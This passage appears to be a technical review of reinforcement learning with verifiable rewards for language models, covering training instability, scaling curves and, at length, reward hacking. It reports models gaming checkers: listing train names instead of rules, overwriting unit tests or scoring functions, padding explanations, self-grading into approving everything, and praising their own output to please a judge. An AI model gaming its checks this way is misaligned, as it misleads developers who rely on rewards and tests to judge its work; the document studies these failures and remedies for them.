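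Clipping also changes how much tokens count, because it leaves some out. When GRPO's upper limit was set to 20%, 24% or 28%, the mismatch grew fastest at 20%, the tightest limit. It didn't grow this way with GSPO. This comparison is harder to interpret because the clipping limit affects many other things about a run.

The best evidence comes from adding an error on purpose. Starting from the stable GSPO setup, Dong and colleagues multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. The mismatch began to grow, faster with larger multipliers, and the model's performance fell and did not recover. Ignoring those tokens had a similar effect on the mismatch. But giving each token a random weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 caused nothing unusual.

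The GSPO paper attributes GRPO's collapses to noisy token weights, but in Dong and colleagues' tests, random noise was harmless while a consistent bias caused damage. They tried only one level of noise, so very large random errors may still be harmful.

These experiments show fairly convincingly that biased token weights can make the mismatch grow, but they give less support to the proposed mechanism. The researchers tracked a rough substitute for the extra term and found that it rose in a run with a multiplier of 2, but the growing mismatch could have caused that rise. They also say that their theory doesn't fully explain collapse.

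It is unclear how far the warning about token weights extends. Luo and colleagues' STARE similarly gives extra weight to rare tokens in correct answers, yet a dense model trained with it kept improving. STARE's entropy target may be part of the reason, and dense models also seem less fragile. Over the same number of GRPO training steps, the mismatch rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in the MoE model, but only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in a dense 7-billion-parameter model. The dense model was smaller and was trained on different data, so architecture may not explain all of the difference.

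A growing mismatch also distorts the weights further, especially for rare tokens. Dong and colleagues think this loop is why going back to an earlier checkpoint often fails to save a run, a problem the GSPO paper also reports.

### More precise numbers and reproducible inference

One proposal for reducing the mismatch at its source is to train in FP16 instead of bfloat16. Both are 16-bit formats, but FP16 uses more of its bits for precision and fewer for range. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/8, while FP16 can represent multiples of 1/64. If a token's raw score is near 20, rounding it to bfloat16 can change the token's probability by about 6%, compared with less than 1% in FP16. However, FP16 can't represent numbers above 65,504 or very small ones, so developers have to guard against out-of-range values.

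Another proposal is to make inference reproducible, so that an input gives the same result no matter what else is in the batch. If the training program then does its arithmetic in exactly the same way, its results match those of inference to the last bit. Li and colleagues list both proposals among the engineering remedies but don't test either in their experiments. Neither proposal would help with staleness, and Dong and colleagues warn that such changes usually require extra computation.

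In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change, computing only the last layer in 32 bits in both programs. Adding this to their baseline raised the pass rate they expected after unlimited training from 0.52 to 0.61.

### Which choices raise the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU hours to study which settings matter in long runs. One run took 100,000 GPU hours, about as many as R1-Zero's whole run, but on much newer chips. In most experiments, they trained a dense 8-billion-parameter model on math problems and measured its average pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from training.

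They found that the pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The fit for the final recipe, ScaleRL, gave A = 0.61, C_mid = 2,542 GPU hours and B = 1.92. With these values, the run makes 90% of its eventual gain in the first 8,000 GPU hours and 97% in the first 16,000.

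The curve is useful because it can predict the result of a long run from its first part. When fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the 100,000-hour run, it closely predicted the rest. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the model's pass rate was leveling off near 0.65. Repeated runs of ScaleRL suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

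The first round of experiments varied one setting at a time. The loss function and numerical precision both had a large effect on the performance ceiling. GSPO and CISPO reached much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. CISPO combines truncated importance sampling with a basic policy-gradient update, so a token with a high importance ratio still contributes to the update with a capped weight, whereas DAPO's clipping may drop it. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all made little difference, which suggests that this choice matters less in long runs than the dispute over GRPO's division implies.

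Scaling up the run also raised the ceiling, although two of the changes slowed early progress considerably:

| Run | Ceiling (A) | GPU hours to half the gain (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger MoE model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

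A short test can lead you to choose the wrong batch size. After 16,000 GPU hours, the small-batch run has made 97% of its total gain, while the large-batch run, whose total gain is larger, has made only 66% of it.

How the system handled staleness mostly affected speed. Of the 80 chips, 64 generated text and 16 trained the model. Sending new weights to the generators immediately, even mid-answer, was much more efficient than alternating between generating a large batch and training on it. Letting the training program get up to four or eight steps ahead of the generators worked equally well. A moderate delay is evidently safe with a good correction, unlike the 40 steps with unchanged weights in Li's experiment.

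The second round of experiments makes the findings about the ceiling less clear. Khatri and colleagues started from the complete ScaleRL recipe and reversed one choice at a time, training for 16,000 GPU hours each time. All the ceilings were within the margin of error. Going back to DAPO's loss lowered the fitted efficiency B from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely affected the ceiling. 32-bit precision made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped with Scout. The settings probably protect against some of the same problems, so a run can do without one if it has the others.

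Khatri and colleagues also had trouble with GSPO, as several runs diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the 8-billion-parameter runs but not those with Scout, and they found no bug that explained this. These failures contradict the GSPO paper's claim to have resolved the stability problems of MoE training, but the setups differed. Khatri's team used clipping limits about ten times as wide, because the original ones had worked poorly, and took the old probabilities directly from the inference engine. CISPO was more stable and performed about the same with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

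A simpler warning sign was the share of answers cut off by the length limit. When it reached 10% to 15%, training usually became unstable and did not recover on its own. ScaleRL keeps this share low by interrupting long reasoning with a sentence saying that time is up, and the model then has to answer. In the 8-billion-parameter runs, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

### A developer's report from 2026

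The Qwen team still used GSPO in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains MoE models with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters to predict how a software environment, such as a command line or a phone app, will respond to an agent's action. The report lists three threats to stable training, and the mismatch between the generation and training programs isn't one of them. This may be because the predictions are typically only a few hundred to a few thousand tokens long, so small differences add up over fewer tokens.

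The most abrupt failure came from the training data. The team first made several training examples from each recorded multi-turn session with an environment. These examples shared most of their text, and training soon collapsed. Using only one randomly chosen turn from each session solved the problem.

The choice of reward also affected stability. When a judge model only decided whether a response could have come from a real environment, training barely converged, because the judge rejected too many good predictions. Training was stable when the judge instead scored five separate qualities and its scores were combined with a rule-based checker where one was available. The judge's scores made up 90% of the combined reward, so this is only partly RLVR. The model still learned to raise the judge's scores by including praise for its own output in its predictions.

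## How do models earn reward without solving the task?

A model can earn a verifiable reward without solving the task, because the checker tests a consequence of solving it and other things can have the same consequence, as the four-plus-two answer to Beth's problem showed. Verifiable rewards still have a reputation for being hard to game, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the checkers for mathematics and code as exact.

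A checker makes a false acceptance when it rewards a bad answer, and a false rejection when it withholds the reward from a good one. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives an example of a false rejection, in which a checker that only compares text rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the reference answer is written in the equivalent form (6 − e²)/(6e²). Reward hacking usually depends on false acceptances, because the model has to earn the reward without doing the task.

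### What checkers miss

Tests for code can cover only some of the possible inputs. Lambert's Fibonacci checker, for example, checks only 0, 1 and 10. A function that returns 55 when the input is 10, and otherwise returns the input unchanged, passes all three tests but is wrong for almost every other input.

A program that only matches final answers doesn't check the reasoning. Arunkumar's team measured this on a task in which a model explains why a piece of software allowed or blocked a request. A checker that tested only whether the model named the right decision picked the worse of two explanations 50.4% of the time, which is no better than chance.

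Models can also follow an instruction exactly while ignoring the request it came with. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation containing exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which received full marks from the checker. Three language models acting as judges rated the reply 2.00 out of 10 on average. They rated the model's answer 9.33 when the same request did not include the rule about numbers.

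Finally, a model that can edit files or run code may be able to tamper with the test. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier cases in which models overwrote unit tests, replaced scoring functions or ended a program early to get a passing score. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) mentions another exploit, in which the model returns an object that counts as equal to anything. Better test cases don't help against this kind of cheating. It also causes the most concern, partly because a model that learns it may behave worse in other settings.

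### How a hack spreads

A simple model shows how a rare hack can become the dominant approach. Suppose an honest approach passes the checker half the time, while a hack always passes but makes up only 1% of attempts. Each update multiplies each approach's share of attempts by exp(0.2 × its pass rate), then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

Each update multiplies the honest approach's weight by exp(0.1), or 1.105, and the hack's by exp(0.2), or 1.221. The ratio of hacks to honest attempts therefore grows by a factor of exp(0.1) per update. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 after n updates, where exp(0.1 × n) = 99, so n = ln 99 / 0.1, or about 46.

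| Updates | Attempts that use the hack (%) | Average reward (%) | Attempts that solve the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 23 | 9 | 55 | 45 |
| 46 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 69 | 91 | 95 | 5 |
| 92 | 99 | 99.5 | 0.5 |

Someone watching only the reward would see slow progress followed by a breakthrough, while real success falls from the start.

How fast a hack spreads depends heavily on how often the honest approach passes. If it passes 90% of the time, the hack needs about 230 updates to reach half of the attempts, but if it passes 10% of the time, the hack needs only about 26. The hack's starting share matters less, although a hack the model never tries can't spread. Starting at 0.01% of attempts instead of 1% increases the number of updates from 46 to 92.

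Rad and colleagues similarly compare GRPO to natural selection, because approaches that score above the average become more common. But the worked example relies on the strong assumption that training can't improve the honest approach, so half of that approach's attempts fail at both the start and the end of training.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the opposite case. If each update multiplies the probability of every individual answer by a factor that depends only on its reward, right answers and hacks grow at the same rate, and only the failures shrink. In the example, attempts start as 49.5% right answers, 49.5% honest failures and 1% hacks. Once the failures are gone, about 98% of attempts would be right answers and 2% would be hacks. Real training falls between these two cases, because it improves honest solutions and also makes whole approaches more or less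 common.

### Hacks that grew during training

In the puzzles Helff and colleagues studied, the model reads a description of several trains and their cars, each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". People can write the same rule in many ways, so the checker applies the model's rule to the trains and checks whether it gives the correct labels. A model can pass by stating that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound and so on, without finding any rule.

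To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 368, and the larger GPT-5 took it on 4. GPT-5 mini never took it at low reasoning effort, but did so 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. Over 90% of the shortcuts came in the harder half of the puzzles, where attempts without the shortcut pass least often.

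Some answers presented the list as if it were a rule, for example that a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on. Helff and colleagues worry that this reflects pressure to conceal the shortcut, but it could also be a simple way to meet the requirement to write a rule.

They conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR, because models trained without it never took the shortcut. That comparison is fairly weak, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open OLMo models they tested never took the shortcut either, though all three had RLVR. The third, OLMo 3.1 32B, is more informative because it had the same setup as OLMo 3 32B but longer RLVR, and it took the shortcut 13 times.

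The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. In the run with the original checker, they also tracked the reward the answers would have earned if the trains had been renamed. The two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the original score kept rising while the other leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the checker itself used renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero. They ran each version only once, but the difference is large and appears in the run where one would expect it.

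Arunkumar's team chose a task in which they could calculate the true quality of every rollout. A software gate allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which ones determined each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain the decisions. Its true score fell if it cited features that didn't matter or left out ones that did.

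The researchers then trained the model with deliberately faulty checkers while also recording the true score. One checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Adding irrelevant features never lowers that score, so the model began to pad its explanations. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. On new gates, the first run ended with a score of 0.940 from the faulty checker, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to an average of 0.871.

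Among checkers equally likely to prefer the worse of two explanations, those that scored explanations too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. The proposed reason is that an over-generous checker rewards bad explanations, which the model can then learn to produce, while an over-strict one mostly fails to reward good attempts. A repeat of the experiment with different software gave a ratio of 3.2, but with a plausible range of 1.0 to 10.5. The padding checker also did much less damage in the repeat, between 0.02 and 0.10 compared with 0.22 originally.

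The difference also looks smaller in the final scores. A checker that misread each feature at random 15% of the time left the model with true scores of 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs, about as bad as the padding checker. The ratio of 2.3 appears only after adjusting for how often each checker ranks explanations wrongly and how many updates carry any signal. It is reasonable to expect false acceptances to be the more dangerous kind of systematic error, but the study doesn't establish how much more dangerous they are.

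Yoon and colleagues found a similar divergence in five model setups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 95,000 requests, each with one to five instructions that a program could check. On a separate benchmark, the average score for following instructions rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

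At least some of that fall in quality was avoidable, since a modified reward raised the instruction score to 34.64 and kept quality at 4.59. Part of it may have been unavoidable, because it is harder to write a good answer under odd restrictions.

### Wrong programs that didn't spread

Zhang ran a similar comparison on ordinary code and got a much less alarming result. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, which has about three tests per exercise. MBPP+ adds about 105 tests to each. One version of the training based the reward on the original tests, and the other used only the extra tests. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

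The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new problems, which Zhang always scored with extra tests, they were only 0.20 points behind, with a likely upper limit of 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth in this share either, although for one of them the statistical test could easily have missed a moderate rise.

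Zhang classified all 2,821 programs that earned reward on the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 47.57% were definitely wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

Most of these mistakes seem to have been in the model before training. Zhang sampled programs from three untrained models on 11 exercises that kept producing false acceptances. On nine of them, the untrained models' accepted wrong programs gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. The mistakes also didn't converge on a trick. On the exercise with the most mistakes, all 55 definitely wrong programs were different.

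This explains why the hack in the worked example spreads while Zhang's errors didn't. Listing train names works on every puzzle of its kind. A program that mishandles an empty list on one exercise passes only because the tests missed the mistake, and repeating it elsewhere earns nothing. When a right program and a wrong one both pass, they also get the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't directly favor the wrong one.

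Zhang's result covers short exercises and small models. It is good evidence that weak tests don't always lead to worse models, but we can't infer much from it about long tasks in which an agent can find a trick and reuse it.

### Random errors mostly cancel

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR tolerates a checker's errors or amplifies them. Much of the case for tolerance comes from experiments with random errors.

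Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and sometimes reversed every test result in a group of rollouts. A reversal turns each advantage A into −A. If it happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

At 20% noise, the average signal is therefore 60% as strong as without noise but still points in the right direction. The model's score stayed within 1 percentage point of noise-free training up to 20% noise, and within about 2 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the plausible range at 20% noise ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 40% noise, the score dropped substantially.

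Reversing whole groups also seems to be one of the less harmful kinds of noise. At a rate of 10%, it gave a best score of 0.891 out of 1, compared with 0.900 without noise. Reversing the results of individual rollouts gave 0.864, and reversing individual tests gave 0.854, though with only two runs each. One likely reason is how GRPO scales rewards. If a checker accepts one of eight wrong answers by accident, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, but if the whole group is reversed, all eight answers get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

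Rad and colleagues reduce a checker's error rates to one number:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A checker's J is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. On average, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, training gradually eliminates wrong answers, and the checker's errors only slow this down. If J is negative, training eliminates the right answers instead. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems showed this switch at J = 0.

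This result holds only if the error rates are the same for all wrong answers. In the worked example, the checker accepts every right answer and at first only 2% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.98. As the hack spreads, the share of wrong answers that pass rises to 67% after 46 updates and 99.5% after 92. J never becomes negative, yet the right answers almost vanish, because the approach that produces them also fails often and so earns less reward on average than the hack.

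### Systematic errors can become a target

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested checker errors that follow a pattern. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate checker, the success rate rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added one systematic error at a time to the checker.

False rejections mostly caused delays. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

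False acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer that contained "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and stopped improving too early, though most of its reasoning stayed sound. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like Python code and make up its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. In one example, it gave −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637.

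The two words differ in whether the answers containing them were better or worse than average before training. Egashira and colleagues found that rewarding a common phrase that tends to appear in good answers usually stops progress early, while rewarding a common phrase that tends to appear in bad answers usually causes a collapse. Rare phrases that appeared in bad answers usually disappeared before they did harm. The hack in the worked example spreads from 1% because the honest approach never improves, but in these runs honest answers were improving quickly.

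The checker's overall error rate predicted the results of training poorly. In one experiment, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. In another, it accepted only those on one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

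Random errors may have a different effect. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of GSM8K in which random false rejections did more damage than random false acceptances. This fits the other results, because a model can learn to exploit false acceptances only if they are predictable.

### When the model makes the same mistake everywhere

*Wrong the Same Way* offers a possible explanation for the disagreement. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the total number of accepted errors fixed.

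Before training, hacks made up about 13% of accepted answers. When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, this share fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share rose to 16% and accuracy ended at 84.0%.

The network uses the same parameters for every problem. If it writes "37" and the checker accepts it, the update makes "37" a little more likely on other problems too. If the checker rejects "37" on those problems, their updates make it less likely again. Updates from many problems therefore reinforce a wrong answer that the checker accepts almost everywhere, while a wrong answer accepted on only one problem is made less likely by updates from all the others. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, this difference disappeared.

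The rise from 13% to 16% is within the margin of error, and half of the ten runs ended below the starting share. The effect is clearer with GRPO, where the hack share fell by about 10 percentage points when the errors were scattered and rose by about 66 when they were all the same. At high learning rates, even scattered errors could grow.

This fits the larger studies fairly well. The false acceptances in Zhang's study were specific to individual exercises and didn't grow, while listing train names earns reward on every puzzle. Li and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how widely the errors in those studies were shared across problems.

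Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general condition. They assume a checker that accepts every right answer and some hacks, and treat training as a smooth process. Let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers. Let G, H and N be the directions in which changing the parameters most increases the log probability of right answers, hacks and rejected answers. The share of hacks grows when

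(H − G) · (G − N) + q · |H − G|² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that favor right answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over right answers. It is negative if those changes make hacks less likely relative to right answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so training reinforces hacks more strongly when they are already common.

The same hack can therefore die out or take over, depending on how common it is at the start. In a small simulation, correctness rose when hacks began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began at 30%, and fell throughout when they began at 50%.

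### Stronger checks

The most direct remedy is to test more of what the task requires. Renaming the trains worked well for Helff and colleagues, and it doesn't require the model to generate extra answers. In Zhang's experiment, the extra tests removed the inflated reward but barely improved the model, so their main benefit at that scale was a more accurate measure of progress.

Stricter tests also reject some correct solutions, as the faulty tests in MBPP+ show. Egashira's results suggest that stricter tests are usually still worth using when these errors are systematic, because a model can often learn to avoid the rejections and keep improving. But if a checker rejects every answer on some topic, the model can't learn anything about that topic.

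Developers can find many weak tests before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each exercise and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted which exercises would produce false acceptances during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 exercises would remove about half of the false acceptances.

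The number of errors a checker makes isn't always enough to decide which to fix first. Li and colleagues started with a checker that accepted two wrong answers on each multiplication problem, one of which was the same for every problem. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. At their standard learning rate, accuracy was 8 points higher after removing the shared wrong answer than after removing the ones that varied between problems. At three times that rate, it was 38 points higher. The checker's own reward was at least 97.3% in every case, so it didn't reveal the difference.

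### Auditing a sample of answers

Moya and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Two worlds could have the same checker, but in one every answer it accepts is right, while in the other some are wrong. The model gets the same rewards in both, so its rollouts and updates look the same too. No method that uses only the rollouts, rewards and updates can distinguish the two worlds, or guarantee to reduce hacks without also reducing right answers.

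The proof assumes no outside knowledge of what a right answer looks like. A person who reads the rollouts has that knowledge and would immediately notice a list of train names. Reading the rollouts is therefore an audit, a judgment of correctness that doesn't come from the checker.

Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the training. They work out which change to the parameters would make the audited hacks less likely, remove the part of it that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and add the rest to the normal update. Acceptance then rises as fast as before, but more of the accepted answers are correct.

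The researchers tested this on a task in which a model with half a billion parameters replaces digits by following a set of rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were right. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and when they audited a random quarter, 95.2% were.

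These results are impressive, but the setting was favorable. The researchers had taught the model the hack beforehand, so there were many examples to catch from the start, and every audit was correct. If a hack were rare, audits would find few examples, and human auditors make mistakes.

A simpler version is to occasionally replace the faulty checker with an accurate one. Egashira and colleagues found that doing this in one of every ten updates kept most runs from stopping too early. That wasn't enough for a run heading for collapse, which needed the accurate checker in every second update. The model usually kept triggering the false acceptances, but learned to combine this with correct arithmetic.

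### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, a simple formula can remove them on average. Suppose the checker accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. Replace each reward r with

(r − f) / (t − f)

With t at 0.9 and f at 0.2, an accepted answer gets 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7, or −0.29. A right answer then earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, the same as with a perfect checker.

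GRPO cancels this correction completely when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Without the division, the correction only makes all the advantages larger by the same factor. Egashira and colleagues report that a different correction, by Cai and colleagues, recovered performance lost to random errors, but they describe it as effectively a change in the learning rate.

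The formula doesn't help against hacks, because it gives every accepted answer the same reward. The list of train names would get 1.14, the same as a proper rule.

### Rewarding what the checker leaves out

Another option is to keep the checker and add a reward for the part of the task it ignores. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that any checker that rewards complete explanations also penalize irrelevant features, since a model could otherwise pad its explanations without losing reward.

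For instruction following, Yoon and colleagues use the original model as a rough guide to whether an answer addresses the request. Before training, this model answers each request once with the extra instructions and once without them. The likelihoods it assigns to these two answers, as replies to the request alone, set the ends of a range. During training, an answer that meets at least one instruction gets a small bonus if its likelihood falls within that range. An answer below the range keeps its normal reward, and one above it gets nothing. The upper limit is necessary because rewarding likely text without one led the model to repeat itself.

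This is the modified reward that kept quality at 4.59. It reduced the improvement in following instructions from 18 points to under 8, though some of the lost improvement had come from answers like "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". On three other benchmarks with broader criteria than the training checks, models trained with it beat their original versions in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with only 14 for models trained with the ordinary reward.

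The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model is a less selective remedy. It tends to preserve the reference model's proportion of hacks, which helps only if training would otherwise increase it. In the multiplication experiment with scattered errors, training without the penalty reduced hacking. A strong penalty brought hacks back to their original share and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

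## What happens where no reliable checker exists?

Suppose someone asks a model whether to take a job in another city. A program can confirm that the reply is under 500 words and mentions rent, but bad advice can meet both conditions, and two good replies may recommend opposite things. Essays are hard to check for the same reasons. A mathematical proof is either valid or not, but the argument itself is the answer, so a program that applies fixed rules has no final number to match, and it can't check reasoning written in ordinary prose.

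When a question has no exact checker but does have a short reference answer, a language model can judge whether a reply means the same thing. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this method, along with fixed rules, as a robust defense against reward hacking, but mainly for answers of a phrase or a sentence. For longer work, developers have to replace the checker with something that only estimates quality.

### Learned reward models

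DeepSeek took several precautions with the reward model that scored R1's helpfulness. It showed the judging model each pair of answers in random order, kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length, and scored only the final summary, not the reasoning. Even so, in one run that DeepSeek plotted, the reward trended upward while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek attributes this to biases in the reward model, so it used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

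The plot is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks, because the helpfulness model didn't measure programming. A model could lose some programming skill while really becoming more helpful in conversation. A fall in an independent measure of helpfulness would have been more convincing. But the rising reward clearly didn't reveal that the model was getting worse at something DeepSeek cared about.

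DeepSeek also tried a reward model that scores individual steps, like the one Lightman and colleagues had built, but abandoned it. Outside neatly laid-out problems, steps are hard to define. They are also hard to check, since models may label them poorly and people can't label enough of them. DeepSeek also raises its usual objections to reward models, reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. Like Lightman and colleagues, it still found step scores useful for choosing among finished answers. Errors are less harmful there because a wrong score leads to only one bad choice, whereas in training the model learns to reproduce whatever earned the score.

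Programming allows a direct comparison because the same task can be rewarded by running tests or by a reward model. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 contest problems. Some runs rewarded programs for passing tests, and others used scores from AceCodeRM-7B, a reward model for code. When the model could revise its program over up to four attempts, the reward-model run collapsed after about 190 steps, while the test-based runs stayed stable. With a single attempt, the reward-model run finished but averaged about 0.9 points below ordinary pass-or-fail training across the benchmarks.

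They attribute the collapse to the reward model wrongly scoring programs unlike those it was trained on. That is plausible, but their plot of the collapse shows only the share of programs that passed the tests, not which programs the reward model scored highly at the time, so some other instability could have been responsible.

### Models that judge themselves

A developer without a better judge can have the model grade its own answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on requests with several explicit instructions. A DeepSeek model wrote a checklist for each request in advance. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of checklist items that an answer meets. For example, if the checklist requires a certain length, requires a keyword and bans a word, an answer that meets the first two requirements but uses the banned word gets 2/3.

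They trained Command R7B, a model from the company Cohere, and tested it on IFEval, where fixed rules can check whether each instruction was followed. The reward used those rules only in the last row of the table.

| Who graded the answers during training | Steps | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9 |
| The model being trained | 400 | 55.1 |
| The model being trained, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
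| The starting model | 200 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0 |
| Fixed rules | 500 | 88.9 |

Without safeguards, self-grading lowered the model's score by nearly 19 points, a failure Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse". The same parameters write the answers and grade them, so an update can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the grader more lenient, and nothing in the objective favors better answers. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, and those differences disappear once the grader approves every answer.

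With the starting model as a separate, fixed grader, the model being trained learned practically nothing, but it wasn't damaged either. This suggests that the damage came from changing the grader during training, and that a fixed grader has to be better than the starting model to be worth using.

The remedy trains the model as a grader too, using examples with known labels and some of its own recent answers. It also has the model grade each item several times and penalizes "yes" votes on answers that failed the checklist as a whole. With eight votes per item, the model reached 77.0%. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show that the remedy prevents a collapse over 400 steps. The remedy also needs a source of labeled examples, which removes part of the appeal of self-grading.

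### Rewarding the most common answer

Another approach uses no judge. The model answers a question several times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every rollout that agrees with it. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) reports that this often improves reasoning at first, but in long runs the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. In the worst cases, the model gives the same answer to every question.

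The early gains make sense because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single attempt, as it was for R1-Zero on AIME. Training on the vote can move single attempts closer to the vote's accuracy. For a question with two possible answers and three attempts, Ding calculates the average push toward an answer with probability p as

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is +0.048 at p = 0.6 and −0.048 at p = 0.4. The model therefore becomes more likely to give the answer it already gave most often, which helps on questions where that answer is right and hurts on the others.

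That doesn't explain why all problems would end up with the same answer, or why the size of the training set matters. Ding cites experiments by He and colleagues in which training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking.

The proposed explanation is that some parameters mostly affect one problem, while others shift every answer the same way, for instance toward a particular number. With N problems, the parameters for any one problem get only 1/N of the training signal, but the shared parameters get signal from all of them. While the model's confidence in its answers is below about 79%, a small shared bias can change the outcome of some votes, and training on those outcomes reinforces the bias. The bias stops growing once the model consistently gives one answer to each problem. This takes longer with a larger training set, so the bias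 has more time to grow.

In simulations where half the problems favored each answer, collapse began at about

N = 2.6 / (λ² · ln(0.0962/F))

where λ is how strongly the shared lean affects each problem and F is the push at the starting probability. With a made-up λ of 0.1, that is about 370 problems if the model starts out 60% sure of its answers and 1,900 if it starts out 70% sure. Above 79%, a small lean dies out however many problems there are.

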